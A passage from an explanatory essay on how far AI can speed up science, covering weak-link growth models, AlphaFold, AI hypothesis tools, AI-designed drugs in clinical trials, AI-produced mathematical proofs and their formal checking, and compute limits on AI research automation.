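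Taken literally, though, their formula has no cap. By that formula, if AI doubled productivity in each of the three stages before testing, science would become eight times as productive with no extra tests. This is plausible if better questions and designs make each test more likely to succeed, but wrong if the laboratory receives eight times as many ideas and still tests the same number.

Charles Jones, a co-author of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, has developed a model with a much stronger limit. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat the economy as a set of tasks that are all essential, so that the slowest ones, or "weak links", limit output. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of spending, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, then

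gain in output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

With an elasticity of 0.3 and a third of the economy automated, output rises by only 19%. Jones and Tonetti's simulation also lets automation speed up the production of ideas. In their January 2026 draft, output per person is 4% above its old trend after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. Their March draft lowers these figures to about 3% and 13%.

The forecast depends heavily on its assumptions. Its estimate of past automation comes from asking ChatGPT how many tasks machines had taken over. Halving ChatGPT's answers shrinks the estimated yearly gap between improvement in machines and in workers from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. A second simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential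 tasks always need people.

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects few of the weak links that remain after 2030 to involve human labour. That matters less for biology, where some experiments have to wait for mice to age, whether a person or a robot runs them.

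These forecasts are for the whole economy, so they don't contradict Amodei's forecast for biology. Medicine could advance very quickly while total output barely changed, because output doesn't include the value of living longer. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of related work by Charles Jones, suggests that gains in health could matter more to people than gains in output.

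The formula is still useful for biology if s is the share of research spending that goes on thinking. The table shows the speed-up from unlimited thinking, using the rough 29% from the section on American biomedicine and the 70% from the first section.

| Share spent on thinking | Speed-up at elasticity 0.3 | At 0.5 | Elasticity needed for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.87 |
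| 70% | 1.7 | 3.3 | 0.66 |

Unless thinking can replace experiments fairly easily, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to get more out of each experiment or to expand laboratory capacity.

### AlphaFold: a prediction in place of an experiment

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best example of computation replacing an experiment. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and its shape largely determines what it does. Measuring one shape with X-rays or an electron microscope can take months or years, while AlphaFold predicts it from the protein's amino acid sequence, often in minutes.

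A 2020 contest compared predicted protein shapes with shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Roughly two-thirds of AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as the measurements. By 2022 DeepMind had published more than 200 million predicted shapes, about a thousand for every one that biologists had measured. Blekhman quotes DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, as calling this a billion years of PhD time done in one year. The figure presumably assumes five years of work on each of 200 million proteins, but nobody would have spent that long on most of them, so it greatly overstates the value of the predictions.

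AlphaFold also depended on laboratory work, because DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein shapes that biologists had measured and shared over half a century. Few other areas of biology have such a large and consistent dataset, so AI may not repeat this success quickly elsewhere.

Biologists still measure protein structures experimentally. Terwilliger and colleagues concluded in 2023 that AlphaFold's predictions "accelerate but do not replace" experiments, after comparing predictions directly with X-ray data. Many matched closely, but some with high confidence scores were wrong in important details. DeepMind has cited an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, in which scientists who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more newly measured structures. Some of the difference may arise because busy laboratories are more likely to adopt a new tool. But a biologist can use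 a rough prediction to interpret an unclear measurement, so prediction may well complement experiment even here.

The results for drug discovery are mixed. In 2024 Lyu and colleagues used a computer to search huge libraries of molecules for ones that might fit two proteins in the human body. They searched once with AlphaFold's predicted shapes for the proteins and once with measured ones, then made and tested the most promising molecules. About half bound to one protein and about a quarter to the other, and the predicted shapes did as well as the measured ones. AlphaFold could therefore save biologists from having to measure a protein's shape first, but most of the molecules chosen for the second protein did not bind to it.

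Wong and colleagues tried a harder task in 2022, using AlphaFold's shapes for 296 essential proteins of the bacterium *E. coli* to predict by software which proteins 218 antibacterial compounds would attack. When they checked the predictions for 12 of the proteins in the laboratory, the results were no better than chance. Much of the error came from the software that fits molecules to proteins, not from AlphaFold, but a correct shape was still not enough to predict which drug would work.

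A predicted shape is even less useful for judging whether blocking a protein will help a patient. But it is too early to judge AlphaFold by the number of new medicines. If a drug takes 12 years to develop, one started when AlphaFold was released in 2021 would reach patients in 2033.

### Co-Scientist's ideas on superbugs and liver disease

AlphaFold does one task, while newer systems propose ideas about almost any question in biology. Google DeepMind built one of these, Co-Scientist, from language models that suggest, criticise and rank hypotheses. The company's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes two of Co-Scientist's successes.

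José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. They found that pieces of bacterial DNA can pick up tails from viruses and use them to enter new species. The team had not published this finding when Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist in 2024. Within two days it returned five explanations, with the team's at the top.

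This doesn't mean that Co-Scientist did ten years of work in two days, because the team had spent much of that time on experiments. The team had also published an important clue in a 2023 paper about how this DNA steals viral tails, and *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that Google had given Co-Scientist that paper. Penadés told the magazine that the pieces of the answer were already in print and that the system had put them together. Putting them together is useful, and it might have saved his team from following wrong leads.

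The case provides little evidence of how often Co-Scientist is wrong, because the laboratory had already confirmed the top idea and had not tested the other four. Penadés chose a question whose answer he knew, so the case was a good test of reasoning but added no validated knowledge.

The liver test did produce new results. Gary Peltz at Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two and Co-Scientist suggested three. In tests on living human liver cells, neither of his choices helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and promoted cell regeneration.

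Three of the five ideas failed, including one from the AI. The result is encouraging, but five drugs are far too few to compare the AI with an expert. Even if chance alone had decided who proposed which drug, the two that worked would both have been Co-Scientist's 30% of the time. Also, many drugs that help cells in a dish don't help patients.

### Robin and the drug for failing eyesight

The nonprofit FutureHouse used its system, Robin, for a larger part of the research cycle. Robin looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It read the literature and proposed helping a layer of cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. It then listed drugs that might do this and suggested an experiment, which people carried out.

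According to FutureHouse's 2025 account, the team tested ten drugs in the first round, and the best was a laboratory chemical called Y-27632. The other nine did less or nothing. Robin used all ten results to propose a follow-up experiment and choose better candidates for a second round. Among those candidates the team found ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that doctors in Japan already prescribe, which made the cells take up several times as much material.

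The whole project took about two and a half months. It was quick partly because the team could buy the cultured cells and drugs it used. A commenter on Blekhman's essay noted that Robin had suggested using cells taken directly from eyes and the material they normally clear away. The laboratory instead used a standard cell line and plastic beads, which were faster and easier to get. The experiment therefore shows that ripasudil makes one kind of cell swallow more beads. Finding out whether it saves anyone's sight will take trials that last years, because the disease develops slowly.

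### Is validation the new bottleneck?

Google DeepMind calls AI agents "conjecture machines" and argues that they have made ideas abundant, while testing them remains slow and costly. The company makes money from AI, so its view that "the lab sets the pace" in much of science is worth taking seriously. It has also built a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and pays outside scientists to test its agents' ideas.

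The bottleneck largely predates AI. DeepMind concedes that most scientists already had more ideas than they could pursue and struggled to choose between them. AI makes that choice more important because it adds to the list. A laboratory that picks ideas at random gains nothing from a longer list, but a good ranking would increase the share of its tests that succeed, as in the first section's example of the 200 molecules.

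Nobody knows how good the rankings are, because laboratories usually test only the top candidates. The same commenter suggests adding two or three lower-ranked candidates to each experiment and comparing the results over time. This would be a good test but a slow one, because it takes about 200 tests in each group to reliably tell a 20% success rate from a 10% one.

Mistakes also create more work for experts. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the work on Co-Scientist, warns that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole report. If an expert needs a day to find such an error, checking 100 reports that a system wrote overnight would take 100 days of work.

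Capable, a San Francisco start-up, has tried to remove the bottleneck and claims to go from designing a drug to experimental data in 24 hours, according to Blekhman. The AI that designs drugs is only one of its platform's six parts. The company also has its own animal facility, advance permission for its experiments and veterinarians on standby. It had to reorganise the laboratory to benefit fully from faster design, which suggests that laboratories can shorten some delays that look like biological limits. However, early data on mice don't show whether a drug helps people.

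### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

Drug companies test a new medicine on people in three phases. Phase 1 checks its safety, usually in a few dozen volunteers. Phase 2 looks for signs of a benefit in perhaps a few hundred patients, and phase 3 tries to confirm the benefit in a larger group. About 90% of drugs that enter trials fail, according to Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*.

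The best-known AI-designed drug is rentosertib, which is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. It says this took about 18 months and that it made fewer than 80 molecules, while conventional projects often make thousands. Even with AI, dozens of the molecules it made fell short.

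A phase 2 trial of 71 patients in China, published in 2025, tested three doses against a placebo for 12 weeks, mainly to check safety. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo. The difference is promising because the disease normally makes breathing steadily worse. But a rough calculation from the published margins of error puts it at 119 millilitres, plus or minus 130, so it could be due to chance.

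Human trials have taken up much of rentosertib's development time. Insilico began the project around 2019 and first gave the drug to volunteers at the end of 2021. The phase 2 results came out three and a half years later, and the drug still needed a larger trial.

Other drugs have had mixed results. The table gives well-known examples up to the end of 2025.

| Drug and company | Disease | What the computer did | Result |
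|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib (Insilico) | Lung fibrosis | Chose the target and designed the molecule | Promising in a small phase 2 trial |
| Zasocitinib (Nimbus and Schrödinger, later Takeda) | Psoriasis | Helped design a molecule for a known target | Succeeded in phase 3 |
| DSP-1181 (Exscientia and Sumitomo) | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Designed a molecule for a known target | Dropped after phase 1 |
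| BEN-2293 (BenevolentAI) | Eczema | Chose the target | No clear benefit in phase 2 |
| REC-994 (Recursion) | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Picked out an existing molecule | Dropped after phase 2, when early signs of benefit did not last |
| VRG50635 (Verge Genomics) | Motor neurone disease | Chose the target | No benefit in an early trial |

Zasocitinib got furthest, but it is a doubtful example of AI because its designers relied heavily on physics simulations. They also knew the target was good, because another company's drug against the same protein was already well advanced. The computer helped them make a better molecule for that target. A computer had chosen the target or use of four other drugs, and three of them gave disappointing results. That is a small and selective sample, and most new drugs fail anyway.

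A more systematic count, published in 2024 by Jayatunga and colleagues, found that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase 1 succeeded, well above the usual rate of roughly half. In phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, close to the industry average. With so few trials, the true phase 2 rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

This pattern makes sense because molecules often fail in phase 1 when they are toxic or the body handles them badly, and AI can learn to predict such problems from data on thousands of earlier molecules. Phase 2 tests whether the idea about the disease is right, and AI has far less patient data to learn from. Companies may also have used AI on easier projects, or moved safe but weak molecules into phase 2.

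By the end of 2025, regulators had not approved any drug discovered by AI from the start. In *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson* (July 2026), Albergotti wrote that a generation of drugs from brute-force analysis of huge datasets was about to reach the market. He expects such analysis and automated experiments to matter more than clever hypotheses, but he cites no trial results.

### Faster thinking or better choices?

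AI could help drug development by doing the thinking faster or by choosing better drugs to test. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, including 3 years of thinking. If the thinking becomes 100 times faster, development takes 9.03 years, which is 1.33 times as fast. Patients get each new drug about three years sooner, but if the number of trials stays the same, companies produce the same number of new drugs a year.

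Now suppose that thinking takes as long as before, but better choices raise the success rate in trials from 10% to 30%. If 100 drugs enter trials each year, 30 succeed instead of 10. Tripling the number that succeed is worth more than getting the same 10 three years sooner.

The gain is smaller if trials are short of patients, because drugs that succeed more often also reach the large and expensive phase 3 more often. Suppose the three phases need 50, 200 and 1,500 patients per drug, and 50%, 30% and 67% of drugs pass them, for an overall success rate of 10%. Each approved drug then takes 3,750 patients, including those in trials of the drugs that failed.

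| What changes | Overall success rate | Patients per approved drug | Drugs from the same number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 3,750 | 1× |
| Phase 1 success rises to 87.5% | 17.5% | 3,540 | 1.1× |
| Success rises to 75%, 50% and 80% in the three phases | 30% | 2,540 | 1.5× |
| The same, and drugs work twice as well | 30% | 760 | 4.9× |

The second row uses the phase 1 rate that Jayatunga and colleagues found. This higher rate saves hardly any patients, because most of the extra drugs that pass phase 1 fail later. Safer molecules alone would therefore add few medicines.

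The last row reflects one of Amodei's best arguments. Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work, since it takes a large trial to detect a small benefit. A common rule of thumb is

patients per group = 16 / d²

where d is the benefit divided by how much patients normally vary. A benefit of 0.2 needs 400 patients in each group and one of 0.4 needs only 100. So if drugs worked twice as well, phases 2 and 3 could be a quarter of the size.

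But regulators also need to look for rare side effects. For a drug that people will take for years, international guidelines usually recommend data on about 1,500 people who have taken it, no matter how well it works. Very small trials would therefore be possible mainly for short treatments or very serious diseases.

Amodei points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in about nine months. But infections were so common that researchers could see within months whether the vaccines worked, and governments paid companies to run large trials and build factories at the same time. A trial of a drug to slow Alzheimer's disease has to last long enough for untreated patients to get worse. Even an excellent drug can't shorten that wait much unless scientists find an earlier sign that it is working.

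Asimov Press argues that Amodei confuses the success rate of trials with their speed, and that AI will need rich data from early human studies before it can propose much better drugs. The number of new drugs per research dollar fell for a long time even as many of the tools became far cheaper, which supports the view that faster tools alone are not enough.

The evidence favours better choices as the more valuable route, but AI has not yet shown that it can triple the success rate. So far it has mainly shortened the early design work and produced molecules more likely to pass phase 1. The best evidence that better choices help comes from genetics. In 2024 Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. An improvement that large across all drugs would bring the success rate close to the 30% in the example.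 But researchers found those links by sequencing the DNA of very large numbers of people and recording their illnesses, so AI will probably need more data of this kind to choose much better targets.

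## Mathematics and AI research: fields that need no laboratory bench

Mathematicians can prove theorems at a desk, without having to wait for patients as drug companies do. In the first section's output formula, thinking is almost the only input to mathematics, so a shortage of laboratory capacity can't limit the gains from more thinking. AI research falls between mathematics and biology. Its researchers don't need a laboratory bench, but they test ideas by training AI models, which takes a lot of expensive computing power.

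### From solved problems to open ones

At first, AI systems did best on problems that somebody had already solved. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs a math test called FrontierMath. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of unpublished research-level problems. In July 2025 the best system solved about 5% of Tier 4. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. Between those dates, Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. But even if errors had caused 42% of correct solutions to be marked wrong in 2025, the true score would have been only about 9%. Epoch discloses that OpenAI paid for the creation of the original test, which is one reason to look for more independent evidence.

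Research mathematicians run a test of AI systems called First Proof. In the first round, in February 2026, OpenAI ran its own model and claimed at least five correct proofs out of ten. It made that claim after experts rejected a proof it had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. In the second round, the organisers did the testing. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) describes the ten problems, which came up in mathematicians' own research. The contributors had solved them but published nothing about them, so an AI system couldn't have memorised the answers.

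Expert referees found that the best system got six or seven of the ten problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests AI on unpublished mathematics problems* reports that one AI proof took a different approach from the human proof and won praise for its originality. But because the test had only ten problems, a score of six is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 26% to 88%.

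Open problems are harder, because nobody knows the answer or even whether current methods can find it. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website listing 1,217 problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. GPT-5 found existing papers, which Bloom had missed, that solved ten problems the site listed as open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager mistakenly announced that GPT-5 had solved them itself, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains. The literature search was useful, but it added no new mathematics.

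Less than a year later, AI systems had solved some open problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test on 68 problems that Bloom picked for their importance and difficulty from the 652 still unsolved. Five AI models each had one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and it solved three more.

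A successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, because most failed. Spending eleven times as much as in the original run raised the number of solved problems from two to five, so extra thinking had diminishing returns even without a laboratory. Astra solved two of the problems every time it tried, while 172 attempts at the unsolved ones all failed. Still, $44,000 is less than a year's pay for an American postdoc, and these problems had been open for decades.

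### How a computer checks a proof

Astra also had to write its Erdős proofs in a form that a computer could check. Mathematicians normally write proofs in words and symbols and skip steps that an expert can fill in. In a formal proof, the author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step in a programming language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows logically from earlier ones. The author has to mark any gap with the word "sorry". Quartz (2026) reported that the ten proofs by Astra that OpenAI released in August 2026 contained no "sorry".

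Formalising a proof can take far more work than finding it. In an example from Epoch, an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem filled 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. This was mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean. The paper could cite the theorem, while the Lean version had to prove it from scratch. If somebody adds the theorem to Lean's library, later proofs can reuse it, so formalisation should take less work as the library grows.

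Lean checks only that the theorem follows from the definitions as written. Suppose a programmer wants to state that every shape of a certain kind can tile a floor, but mistakenly defines that kind so that no shape qualifies. The theorem is then true only because it applies to nothing, and Lean accepts it. Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, which usually takes much less time than reading the proof.

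The Yang–Mills problem shows how much time this can save. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems and concerns equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the first half of the problem, that these equations have a sound mathematical basis. The company asked five physicists to assess the 1,147-page proof. Fifteen days later they said they were satisfied, after checking that the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponded to the right problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they don't claim to fully understand the written proof, which OpenAI had not yet published.

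A formal proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to another Millennium Prize Problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later showed that the Lean code doesn't match the written argument. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But readers of the paper may be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

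### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it got one group of results for roughly every 11. OpenAI says that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent.

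All these figures come from OpenAI. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said people should treat the claim about single prompts as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem. It also had not published the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve, which would show the limits of its abilities.

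A day after the release, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Counting manuscripts exaggerates progress, much as counting papers does. If seven in 30 were typical, about 170 of the 722 would interest specialists, still a remarkable number from one project.

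By late November, about 42% of the main results had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but expects some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

More results followed within weeks. In November Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, announced that an AI had proved a conjecture about quantum computing that he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the result rules out a class of quantum speed-ups that most experts already doubted. Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that some easily defined algebraic expressions cannot be calculated efficiently. Anthropic's proof passed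 three independently written checking programs, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

The table shows how far several of these results had got by early December 2026.

| Result | Computer check | Human assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | Complete, but the code differs from the paper | Mathematicians believe it is correct but have learned little from it |
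| The 722 manuscripts | About 42% of main results | Three withdrawn and others corrected; experts have yet to assess most |
| Yang–Mills, first half | Complete | Five physicists accept that the code addresses the right problem |
| Valiant's conjecture | Complete | No full expert check on record |

Mathematicians have therefore accepted a few major results as probably true, mostly because a computer checked them. Acceptance through journals will take much longer.

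### When human reading becomes the limit

OpenAI says its model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, followed by 17 hours of formalisation and checking, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians were still struggling with the 166-page paper. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). If experts need six months to understand the proof, the machine's 105 hours would be about 2% of the total time, and a faster machine could save no more than that.

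AI-written papers are hard to check partly because the first reader may have to work everything out alone, whereas when people write a paper, at least one person usually understands the proof and can answer questions about it. One senior mathematician found a manuscript about one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). The number of manuscripts alone doesn't explain the difficulty. If each of the 722 took an expert a week to check, 722 mathematicians could finish them all in a week, and the profession already publishes tens of thousands of papers a year.

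Important results can also go unnoticed. On 24 November OpenAI published a long paper on multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Two outside computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that one step also seemed to settle how many logic gates a circuit needs to tell whether a list contains duplicates, a question open since the early 1970s. Zamir thinks this could matter more than the paper's main result, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026). But the circuit result has no full Lean check of its own, and other experts have yet to confirm it, as Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports.

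How much human reading matters depends on what people want from mathematics. An engineer can use a faster algorithm without understanding why it works. Mathematicians mostly want methods and ideas that help with other problems, and they also use open problems to train students. If an AI system solves a problem and nobody can follow the solution, the field gets an answer without new ideas and can no longer use the problem to train students. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI helped set up says it disapproves of testing unreleased models on hard research problems, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*.

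However, slow human readers may not hold back AI systems. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that OpenAI published a faster method of multiplying matrices in October, then a claimed proof in November that no method can do better. AI systems could build on one another's checked proofs for a long time before people catch up. They could also rewrite the proofs for human readers, which would ease the shortage of readers.

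The Yang–Mills proof also bears on whether mathematics was short of scientists. It builds on work from the 1980s by Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that Balaban's programme was very complicated but had no obvious obstacles, and that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, each additional mathematician like Balaban would have contributed a lot. Yet the Soviet mathematicians who came to the United States mostly displaced Americans from a nearly fixed number of posts. AI systems don't need university posts, so they can add mathematical thinking without displacing people from them, though they do compete with people for readers and problems.

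### Computing power as laboratory capacity

AI researchers rarely know in advance whether a new way of training a model will work, and they can't rely on proofs to find out, so they have to try it. A researcher typically trains one small model with the change and one without it, compares them, and then repeats the test with larger models, because some improvements disappear as models grow. Each test occupies computer chips for minutes to weeks.

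In AI research, computing power plays the part of laboratory capacity, but unlike a biology laboratory, it is also needed to run the AI systems that do the thinking. If a company has 1,000 chips and uses 300 to run AI researchers, it has 700 left for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the computing power for running AI systems, for experiments and for training the final model as separate possible bottlenecks. Human labour is another if AI agents can do only some parts of the research.

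Better mathematics might ease the shortage of computing power. AI models spend much of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The textbook method takes about n³ steps to multiply two matrices with n rows and n columns, while OpenAI's method takes about n^2.25 steps, apart from a constant multiplier. Ignoring that multiplier, OpenAI's method would be a thousand times faster when n is 10,000. But the multiplier could easily be larger than a thousand, which would make the new method slower at any size that AI companies use.

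### One dataset and two opposite answers

The near-zero elasticity mentioned in the first section comes from one of two models in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Wu. In their other model, thinking and computing power are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the companies' mix of computing power and researchers changed as prices changed. If a company keeps its costs as low as possible under the first section's output formula, then

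K/L = c × (w/r)^σ

Here K is the computing power used for research, L the number of researchers, w their pay, r the price of a unit of computing power, σ the elasticity of substitution and c a constant. If computing power becomes cheaper relative to pay, companies that can easily replace researchers with it will buy much more of it per researcher, while companies that can't will hardly change the mix.

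In the baseline model, every unit of computing power counts equally. The alternative assumes that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the training run of a leading AI model, so laboratory capacity is the number of such experiments a company can afford. As leading AI models grow, each experiment takes more computing power and so costs more.

The same data can support both answers. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the price of computing power halves relative to researchers' pay, companies buy eight times as much of it per researcher, and leading models take eight times as much computing power to train.

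| | Baseline model | Frontier-experiment model |
|---|---|---|
| What the company buys | Units of computing power | Experiments as large as leading models |
| Change in price, relative to pay | Halved | Up fourfold |
| Change in amount per researcher | Up eightfold | None |
| Elasticity of substitution | 3 | 0 |

In the baseline model, companies bought far more of something that became cheaper, which suggests easy substitution. In the alternative model, companies ran as many experiments per researcher as before, even though experiments became four times as expensive, which suggests that researchers can't do without them.

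A compromise between the two models doesn't solve the problem. If the computing power needed for a useful experiment had grown only 2.8-fold, the number of experiments per researcher would have risen 2.8-fold while each became 40% more expensive. The formula would then give an elasticity of −3, which makes no sense. Companies probably bought more computing power mainly because investors gave them more money and larger models worked better, not because of prices. Whitfill and Wu also warn that they had limited data on research computing and pay, and four companies are a small sample.

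The estimates therefore do little to settle the size of the elasticity, but they show that the main question is whether experiments have to grow with the leading models. If they do, more thinking adds almost nothing without more chips, but if researchers can learn what they need from small models, more thinking can achieve a lot with today's chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that nobody yet knows which is true.

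### When the product can do the research

A better AI system can help design the next one, so some researchers expect AI progress to speed itself up, even with a fixed number of chips. Whether it does depends partly on how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites work by Ho and Whitfill, who estimate this number at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research.

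Suppose AI does all the research and doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, because research gets harder as fast as the effort grows. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, and if r is 1.9, it takes 28% less. If the first doubling took a year, the fifth would take about seven and a half months at 1.2 and just over three months at 1.9.

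This calculation assumes that computing power for experiments never runs short. If thinking and computing power are strong complements, doubling the thinking alone gives much less than twice the research effort, and the acceleration may never start. The estimates of r come from years when people did most of the work, so they may not hold when thousands of copies of one AI system work on the same problem, because the copies might all try the same ideas.

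*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways in which better software can help. It can make AI systems cheaper to run, so that a company can afford more of them, or let them do tasks that only people could do before. The distinction matters if research tasks are complements. For example, if people have to choose the questions and AI systems do everything else, making the systems cheaper will help less and less, and only systems that can also choose good questions will remove the limit.

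*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a similar test. Better algorithms can make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they also produce more capable AI systems that can help find it. Progress accelerates by itself only if these two effects together mean that a 1% improvement in algorithms speeds up further improvement by more than 1%. Evidence in September 2026 indicated that these feedback loops were getting stronger but could not yet sustain themselves.

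### What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies have the best data on this question, but they also have products to sell. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI system, Claude, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research work, up from under 1% in February. The company used its own models for these ratings, and people still supervised the work. Anthropic also reported that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of progress for a sustained period.

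These two findings are consistent. If the 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. A doubling would require AI to remove half of the time. The comparison is rough because the 26% is the share of work that Claude leads, not the share of time it saves. Claude can also speed up work that people lead, and a project that Claude leads may still have to wait for chips. Both figures are self-reported, but the second is more credible because a company that sells AI has little reason to understate its effect.

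Independent evidence is scarcer. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave AI agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering, such as writing code and running experiments, without human help, but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original authors graded the agents' results and rejected both.

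Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have spent months on a question may favour their own approach. But the test is more realistic than most, because the agents had to decide what to try and what would count as an answer. The design resembles that of First Proof, where the best system solved most of the problems. But a First Proof problem is stated precisely, and a proof of it is either right or wrong. In AI research, an agent can run an experiment perfectly and still learn nothing about the question.

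The agents also failed when computing power was available, so a shortage of chips is unlikely to be the whole explanation. For those two questions, the scarce kind of thinking was judgement about what to test, and AI systems still lacked it. Claude's growing share of Anthropic's work suggests that such gaps can close quickly, but the figure doesn't show how difficult or important that work was.

Better estimates would require experiments on research. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity between thinking and computing power. In such a trial, an AI company could give extra chips to some randomly chosen teams and extra AI agents to others, then compare their progress with that of teams that received neither.

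## Laboratories run by robots: can capacity grow as well?

AI could relieve part of the shortage it exposes if robots made experiments as plentiful as ideas. Chemists looking for new materials would benefit at once, because computers predict far more compounds than anyone has tested. Making one by hand may take two weeks, or may still fail after six months of work, says Gerbrand Ceder of the University of California, Berkeley, in Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab*.

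Ceder runs the A-Lab, where robots make and measure inorganic powders, such as possible battery materials. Software analyzes the results and chooses the next experiment, so the laboratory is autonomous as well as automated.

### From powders to the next recipe

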